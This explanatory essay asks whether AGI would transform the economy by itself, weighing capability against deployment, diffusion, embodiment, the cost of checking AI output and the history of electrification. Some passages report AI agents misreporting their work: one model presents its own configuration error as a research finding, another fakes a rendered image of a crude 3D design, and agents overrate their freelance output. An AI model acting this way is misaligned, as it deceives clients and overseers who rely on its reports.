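# Would AGI Change the World by Itself? Capability, Embodiment, Distribution and Deployment

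## What does it mean to say that AGI alone would change little?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that matches people across most tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and people disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. Some expect that a system this capable would transform work, science and politics more or less by existing. Others expect little to change until people build it into products, get those products to users, trust them with real work and connect them to machines that act in the physical world. In late 2026, AI is proving famous mathematical conjectures, but its measured effect on the economy is small.

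### One model, one hospital

Suppose a company has trained a model that reads medical scans. Its *capability* is what it can do when given a well-specified task and the means to do it. The company could test this by showing the model ten thousand stored chest scans with known diagnoses and counting the tumours it finds. Its *usefulness* is the benefit to someone who uses it for real work, minus the time and money spent on setup and checking and the harm done by errors. A model can be very capable without being very useful. If a radiologist has to look at every scan again anyway, the hospital gets a second opinion but saves no time. If the model raises a lot of false alarms, the hospital may perform needless biopsies.

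*Deployment* means putting the model to work in a real setting, with the access and permissions it needs. For a hospital's scan reader, that means a connection to the image archive and patient records, and a rule on whether the model may sign the report or only flag the scan. *Internal deployment* means that the company that built a model uses it in-house, before or without a public release. *Distribution* is how a model reaches users. A scan reader included in the records software a hospital already pays for has an advantage over a slightly better one that the hospital would have to buy separately.

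*Embodiment* means giving an AI a body or machines through which it senses and acts in the physical world. The scan reader has neither, so a person still positions the patient and takes the tissue sample. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. For the scan reader, diffusion would mean thousands of hospitals adopting it, changing shift patterns and training junior doctors differently, and insurers agreeing to pay for it.

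In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses Hinton's remark as a case study in his slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He guesses that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and does not think the reason for the growth is some skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

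### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. Plenty of paid work is physical, but "most" leaves room for a system that does office work and no hands-on work such as nursing. In the charter, OpenAI also said it expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrived. The company has since used the term less. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which replaced much of the charter's language, mentions AGI twice without defining it, compared with twelve mentions in the charter.

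In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the OpenAI definition. They point out that whether a system outperforms people at most work depends on the state of the world, so no laboratory test could establish it. For example, however capable an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. The definition could be made conditional, so that a system qualifies if it *would* outperform people given the necessary access. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nobody could check this in advance, because nobody can convincingly reproduce the messiness of real workplaces. That seems right for medical research but too strong for bookkeeping, where a firm could run a trial.

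Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By this definition, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a remote worker, including internet access, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The response time of the physical world may slow it down.

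In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham uses a much more demanding definition of AGI, a system that can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He argues that the economic effects would have no precedent. The usual objection concerns bottlenecks, steps that limit the output of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Cunningham rejects this objection by definition, because if AI labour can replace human labour everywhere, then a step that still has to wait for a human shows that AGI has not arrived.

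Part of the dispute is therefore verbal. One person says that AGI will change little until it gets a body, and another replies that AGI would change everything. Both can be right if the second is using Cunningham's definition, which includes the ability to do any physical task through a robot, though not a sufficient supply of robots. OpenAI's definition causes similar confusion for a different reason. If AI outperformed people at most paid work, the world would already look very different, so the term would apply only after the change. "AGI alone" describes a situation that could actually occur only under something like Amodei's definition, without some of the access he includes. In that situation, a very capable system sits in a data centre and nobody has yet decided what it may do.

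The sceptics' terminology also has a problem. In an interview, Narayanan describes a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of the big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a system that could do that would be AGI or something close to it, so "normal" is an odd word for it.

Still, agreeing on a definition does not settle the disagreement. Cunningham, who is unsure how much of it is definitional, cites a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts a "rapid" scenario. In it, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can find their way around any home. The experts expected about 1.5% of extra GDP growth over 2025–2050, relative to slow progress. They forecast this modest change even though the scenario included capable robots. Either they did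 not take the scenario literally, as Cunningham worries, or they think something other than ability holds an economy back.

### From invention to diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the fullest account of what else might be needed. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It argues that a better method changes nothing by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to start using the product, and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around it. In his slides, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and a limit on speed for each stage.

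| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Capable models can be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
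| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The scan reader's test score belongs in the top row because no patient has benefited yet. To become a product, the scan reader needs the link to the archive and a display that lets a radiologist check a suspicious spot quickly. Radiologists then have to learn when to trust it. Other questions, such as who is responsible for a missed tumour, are slow to settle. The stages also affect each other. Narayanan argues that AI has used up what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows product development. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to go through all the stages too.

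*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) criticizes people who confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but the guide argues that what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. About 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are old now, but it is still useful to ask what "use" covers.

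This account does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. The theorems of this autumn are therefore not evidence against their thesis, but no capability result could be evidence for it either, and they admit that it can look almost tautological. Testing it requires looking at how fast people and organisations change. The one development they name that would make them more likely to be wrong is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again.

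The chain rests on a distinction between capability and power. Kapoor and Narayanan treat capability as intrinsic to a system, and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on how people set that environment up. A model that reads medical scans has little power if it can only write a note for the radiologist, and much more if it can book the operation. They object that Amodei's definition mixes the two, because proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments require someone's permission. They argue that people can choose to keep a model under human oversight however capable it is, and that businesses will have strong reasons of their own to do so.

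This is hard to fault as a point about words, but it does not settle whether a capable enough system would need anyone's permission, which is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides. Amodei answers the objection that his geniuses have no bodies by saying that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of new ones. He adds that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. If he is right, enough capability brings power with it, and the decision about deployment matters less than Kapoor and Narayanan suppose.

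Their claim that AGI is not a milestone follows from the chain. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effect on the world was immediate. They think AGI would have neither property. They imagine a much better version of o3, the OpenAI model of 2025 that had learned to search the web and use software tools. It would play superhuman chess, if only by downloading a chess program, and would meet several definitions of AGI. It would probably also fail at many ordinary jobs, partly because it could not pick up a new skill from experience until its makers retrained it. Observers would disagree about whether to call it AGI, since each would have a different occupation in mind, and the distance between general ability and a useful product varies enormously by occupation. A company's announcement that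 it had built AGI would then give businesses and governments no reason to do anything in particular.

One can accept much of this and still object to the word "normal". The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this shows what kind of technology AI is. The objection is fair, because we would expect a slow start on either view.

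Kapoor and Narayanan have recently changed their emphasis, though not the mechanism they describe. In May 2025 they called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe advanced AI as a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and complain about people who find a bottleneck and stop thinking.

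### Four claims that sound alike

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, observes that AI has beaten the world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on the bar exam and reached gold-medal level at the mathematics and programming olympiads, yet the world has not changed much, "at least judged by economics and GDP". He calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem for AI. He attributes it mainly to how researchers evaluate models, and little of it to hospitals or laws. Researchers test models on tasks that run without human involvement and score each task separately, which ignores how workers get better at a job by doing it. They then train models to do well on those tests. Yao therefore places the problem near the top of Narayanan's table, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay further down.

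Both could be true, because "AI has changed little so far" can rest on at least four separate claims. They call for different remedies.

- The model is not yet useful. The scan reader does well on the test set and badly on this hospital's old scanner, or it never absorbs the department's habits. Better models and better tests would cure this. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), took a position of this kind that December: either models would soon learn on the job by themselves, or AGI was not imminent. Researchers call lasting improvement of this sort continual learning.
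- The model is useful and people do not use it. Nobody at the hospital has signed the contract, or the staff have never opened the program. Kapoor and Narayanan have a striking example from ChatGPT. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, and their use rose dramatically. The obstacle had been a menu.
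- People use the model, and other steps hold back the result. The scans come back in seconds and the patient still waits two months for a surgeon. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials go on taking years. For them this is where the work starts, with the question of how to make trials faster.
- The model cannot act physically. It finds the tumour and cannot remove it.

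The differences between these complaints matter because AGI would not affect them all equally. On Cunningham's definition, the first and last complaints no longer apply, because a system that can do everything a person can do can also learn on the job and operate through a robot. Much of the complaint about other steps also goes away, since the AI could take over those steps. The remaining obstacles don't depend on ability: a trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, the law may reserve a decision for a doctor, and a hospital may not get around to buying the system. On Amodei's definition, the physical complaint still applies in a weaker form, and how much it matters depends on how many machines there are for the geniuses to control.

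Kapoor, Narayanan and now Rishi Bommasani hold that institutions will set the pace however good the models become. Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, likewise finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting generative AI in entirely ordinary ways. Yao, and Patel in 2025, locate the obstacle in the models and in how researchers test them. Cunningham thinks that AGI in his full sense would overturn nearly everything, and he names the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who seem to think the world could have AGI without that upheaval. Amodei is harder to place, because Kapoor and colleagues link to his forecast of a century's progress in a few years as an example of technological determinism, yet he also expects the physical world to slow down the AI geniuses he envisions. According to a footnote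 that appears in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also expects "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, researchers at Epoch AI debate whether the transformation would come mainly from superhuman researchers or from automating everyday work, including physical work. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), accuse many who write about AGI of treating it as a universal solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress.

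## Why can a model that passes hard tests still fail at a job?

Few jobs are like an exam, where each question comes with everything a candidate needs to answer it and an examiner has already decided what counts as correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argue that this is very little evidence of whether the model can practise law. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives little weight to skills that are hard to test on a computer.

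In about 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and he was right. In *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, a 2026 interview, they discuss the same question about famous problems then unsolved, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Sanderson thought the answer would depend on the proof. Connecting two distant fields would suit a model trained on a vast range of text, but would have little to do with office work. If the proof needed a whole new theory, he would be surprised if an AI that could develop it had no effect on the rest of the economy.

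### Small errors over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If a task has 100 steps and every one must go right, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed about 90% of the time, though the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

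The arithmetic assumes that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another and that nobody corrects mistakes. Real agents can notice and fix some of their own. If the 99% agent fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. If it fixes half of them, the chance is about 61%.

Errors are rarely independent. When they cluster in a few attempts, more of the other attempts have no errors, so the overall success rate is higher than 37%. But clustered errors often share a cause, which can make them harder for the agent to catch. If it has misread its instructions, for example, it will probably check its work against the same misreading.

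*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an agent that failed to catch its own mistake. The researchers gave leading models some of the regular work of their group, Epoch AI, including running a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The setting would have been easy to fix if the agent had recognised the error.

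The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that agents doing freelance projects tended to overrate their own work. Results improved when the researchers added a separate critic agent, which opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back.

Compounding errors are only part of the explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5 this was 2 hours 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, it was only about 26 minutes, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory. If errors occurred at a steady rate throughout a task, the 80% figure would be about 44 minutes.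 The lower figure suggests that GPT-5 failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

One reason is that the model doesn't know how a particular workplace does things. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

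Patel objects that training a model for each task takes too much work. How the dots look depends partly on how this laboratory prepares its slides, so another laboratory would need another model. The biologist also does many other small tasks of this kind, and each would need its own labelled examples and training run. If labelling and training take 80 hours of skilled work and the finished model saves an hour a week, the laboratory would need about a year and a half to recover that time, and by then it might have changed how it prepares slides. A new assistant could learn the task after somebody pointed at a few dots and explained the difference.

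AI companies could reply that they only have to teach a skill once, because every copy of the model then has it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point, also quoted in Second Thoughts, that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so there is no document for a model to read. For example, a new employee soon learns which of two databases is out of date, or which client wants a phone call before any change to the plan.

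Showing the model examples does not always help. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one.

Human employees also improve. A person who hears on Monday that the charts are too busy will probably make simpler ones on Tuesday and keep doing so next year. A model can read notes from earlier sessions, but these help only if someone, or the model itself, wrote down the right lesson. In December 2025, Patel saw no efficient and robust way for AIs to pick up such skills. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought it might take another five to ten years for AIs to learn on the job as well as people do.

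Patel also noted that AI companies were paying for exercises to train their models in web browsing and in building financial models in Excel, which he argued would be a waste if the models were about to learn on the job. This argument seems weaker than the macrophage example, since a company might well pay for Excel training to please this year's customers even if it expected to make that training obsolete. Patel goes further and calls slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities.

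A tool that did well in testing can also fail because of local conditions. The medical software company Epic had a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

### Vague goals

Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can score the attempts, as it can for a proof or a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, explains that the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear.

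Plenty of paid work has goals that no program can reliably check, such as building trust in a brand. One of the freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety uses is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, which has to build that trust and take viewers through the company's process.

Patel remarks to Sanderson that a benchmark and a training environment are not fundamentally different, so whatever is hard to score is also hard to train for. They discuss an extreme case, the French mathematician Évariste Galois. The academy rejected his papers, which were not very coherent, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on the value of his ideas. Training based on the academy's verdict would have discouraged one of the great discoveries in algebra.

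METR has begun to test judgement more directly, with tasks such as designing a new test of AI ability (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong and colleagues at Epoch similarly found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

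### The cost of checking

A model that sometimes fails can still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. With AI, the person spends 5 minutes on setup and 20 on checking, then does the whole task by hand if the model fails. If the model fails a fraction *f* of the time, the task takes 25 + 60*f* minutes on average. At a 30% failure rate that is 43 minutes, a saving of 17. The saving disappears at a failure rate of 35/60, or about 58%. Even a model that never failed would save only 35 minutes if someone still checked its work.

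How long checking takes matters as much as the failure rate. If the check takes 40 minutes because the reviewer has to go through the whole argument again, AI saves time only if its failure rate is below 25%. If an automatic test cuts the check to one minute, AI saves time at any failure rate below 90%. This probably helps explain why programmers adopted AI sooner than most other workers.

All of this assumes that the check catches every failure, but some failures are hard to see. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tested the model Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 simulated workplace scenarios. It scored an average of 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended sequence of steps, but got only about 60% of the individual tool calls right. Kimi also simulated the tools, and an AI did the grading, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.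 Still, work that has the right outline but the wrong details takes a lot of work to check, because the reviewer has to look at everything.

People would spend much less time checking if models reliably flagged their own failures. In the 60-minute example, suppose the model still fails 30% of the time but gives a warning for all of those failures and only those failures. The person could skip the check and redo only the tasks with warnings. The average time would fall to 23 minutes, saving 37 minutes instead of 17.

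Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this on factual questions that a model cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them at maximum effort. In late October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates exclude the questions a model answers correctly, so a model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses at six of the other ten is wrong only six times. But the user can't tell which six, and more capable models don't necessarily guess less. Claude Opus 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis's general index when it came out, yet according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, its guessing rate of 50% was 14 points higher than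 that of an earlier Opus model.

Another way to save time is to have a second AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge ranked newer models in nearly the right order but accepted far too many of their projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the proper software, which AI agents are still poor at using. AI critics are already good enough to find faults for a worker to fix, but a client could not yet rely on their approval.

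### Developers with and without AI

METR tested AI's usefulness directly in a trial with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers and outside experts had expected it to save time. The developers knew their code very well, so they had an unusual amount of unwritten knowledge to explain to a tool.

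METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

The true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer describes AI coding, but the second trial is too weak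 to show how large the gain has become. The first trial still gives reason to be wary of self-reports, since its participants misjudged their own speed.

### Paid work as a test

Two well-known benchmarks based on the kind of work people are paid for give very different impressions of what AI can do. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Somerstep and colleagues note that in GDPval's early results, AI beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations, while agents could complete less than 3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

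Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers on the hiring site Upwork were paid to do. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the early results, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Some files were corrupt or empty, and some images of the same house showed a different design from one view to the next.

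Newer models do much better. Claude Fable 5 has the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index, 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out less than a year earlier. Part of the improvement comes from a more generous setup. The original agents had $30 to spend on each project, while Fable 5 had up to $150 and a critic to review its work.

The latest GDPval figures use a different scale, the Elo rating system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. On GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. These ratings compare models with each other, so they don't measure how often Opus 5 would beat a professional.

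Much of the difference between scores on the two benchmarks is probably due to the kind of work they test. GDPval tasks tend to involve documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of video, audio and 3D design, which require specialised software and several files that are consistent with each other. Models now also do well on other benchmarks of office work with clear instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on the multi-hour investment banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

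Even a perfect score on a benchmark would leave some doubt about whether a model could do the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's agent benchmark in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the tasks in all three are too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, although finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the job.

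Epoch's test comes closer to an actual job, because the people who wrote the tasks also do them. It covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. Hong (2026) tried again with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. However, Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and the group now partly automates that step.

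Price matters as well as quality. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on a typical project from the Remote Labor Index, the client would pay $150 for a 15.8% chance of saving $200, worth about $32. Barak estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same attempt would cost $15 a year later and would be worth making, provided the client could quickly tell whether it had worked.

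### Is the gap just a delay?

Barak agrees that models do worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, and calls the difference a "messiness tax". But he suspects it may only divide the length of task a model can handle by a constant. Suppose a model can do ten-hour tasks on a benchmark but only one-hour tasks in an office. If both lengths double at the same rate, models would be able to do ten-hour office tasks after about 3.3 doublings, so even a tenfold penalty would only be a delay.

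The length of the delay depends on the doubling time. In a January update, METR (2026) put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives four months, which is closer to the recent pace. A tenfold penalty means a delay of about 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 23 months if it is seven.

If Barak is right, the gap could close quickly. He roughly assumes that the share of a job's tasks that take longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the share of tasks it cannot do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI would go from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 97% of them in two years. He calls this projection extremely aggressive, and it ignores diffusion.

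Some evidence supports treating the penalty as separate from the trend. Barak notes that METR's time horizons double at about the same rate at 50% and 80% success, even though the horizons themselves are very different. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10%. This shows only that the benchmark trend is solid, and real work could still follow a different one.

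*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate how well models perform at real work. It compares the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

| Penalty | Doublings to make it up | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
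|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (illustration) | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33 times (Naam, OpenAI) | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 41 times (Naam, Google) | 5.4 | 21 months | 38 months |

Naam finds that the gap is growing. If it stayed constant, a penalty of this size would only cause a delay. The growth is the most direct evidence against Barak's view, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's figures cover only June to October, and the benchmark side of the comparison is estimated from other scores, so errors in that estimate could account for some of the growth.

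The same penalty could convert into more or fewer months, depending on the model's time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

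For some work, length may not be the right measure. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Models still can't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some jobs that take a person several hours. The finding counts against Barak's formula for such projects, since there is no maximum length to divide. It also suggests that compounding errors are not the main reason the projects fail, because if they were, the longest projects would fail most often.

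To tell whether the gap is a delay or something lasting, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same real tasks and the same benchmark. If Barak is right, both time horizons will rise and the ratio between them will stay about the same. If the ratio keeps growing for a few years, or scores on real work level off while benchmark scores keep rising, the gap is more than a delay. Sorting the failures by cause would also help, because corrupt files and missing pages should become rare as models improve, but mistakes that come from not knowing the workplace might not. The most direct test of Patel's worry would be to leave a model in one office for six months, correct it like a new employee, and then compare it with a fresh copy.

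## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise output?

Even if AI agents stop making the mistakes that get their work rejected, the economic effects may take a long time to appear. The engineer Frank Sprague was selling reliable, efficient electric motors by 1885, yet American factories did not gain much from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used that delay to explain why computers seemed to add so little to output in the 1980s, and people who expect AI to spread slowly now make the same comparison.

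### From one engine to many motors

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned a metal shaft, about three inches thick, that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. As Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The shaft turned all day even if most machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

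Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but little had changed inside the building.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. One department could then work late without turning the shafts in all the others. The new arrangement typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a factory at the top of both ranges saved less than 1% of its costs.

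The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, move them when the work changed and run cranes where the belts used to hang. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that buildings could also be lighter and have a single storey, because the walls no longer had to support the shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of getting more output, often 20 or 30% more, from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably wrote many of those reports, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

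The national figures fit this account. The table uses data from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machines | Growth in factory output per hour worked since ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

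Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53%, but output per hour grew no faster than before. In the 1920s the share rose about as much as in the previous decade, but output per hour grew much faster. The most likely reason is that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became common only then. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used it, so Devine infers the timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity.

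Manufacturers had practical reasons to wait. Few would scrap a factory that worked, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and took years to redesign them. Unit drive could also require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Electricity from power companies did not become cheap and widely available until the 1910s.

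David and Wright give the labour market as much weight as electricity in explaining the boom. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers for longer, which suited the new factories. Some of the 72% therefore came from a change in the labour market that had little to do with electric motors.

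### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. From 1950 to 1972 it had grown by about 3.1% a year.

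David had already proposed an answer in *Computer and Dynamo*, which compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. An observer in 1900 could have said of electricity what Solow said of computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which summarises David's argument, reports that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. Computers, too, were less widespread than they seemed. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and similar office machines provided less than 2% of the services of American business equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and about 14% in 1990.

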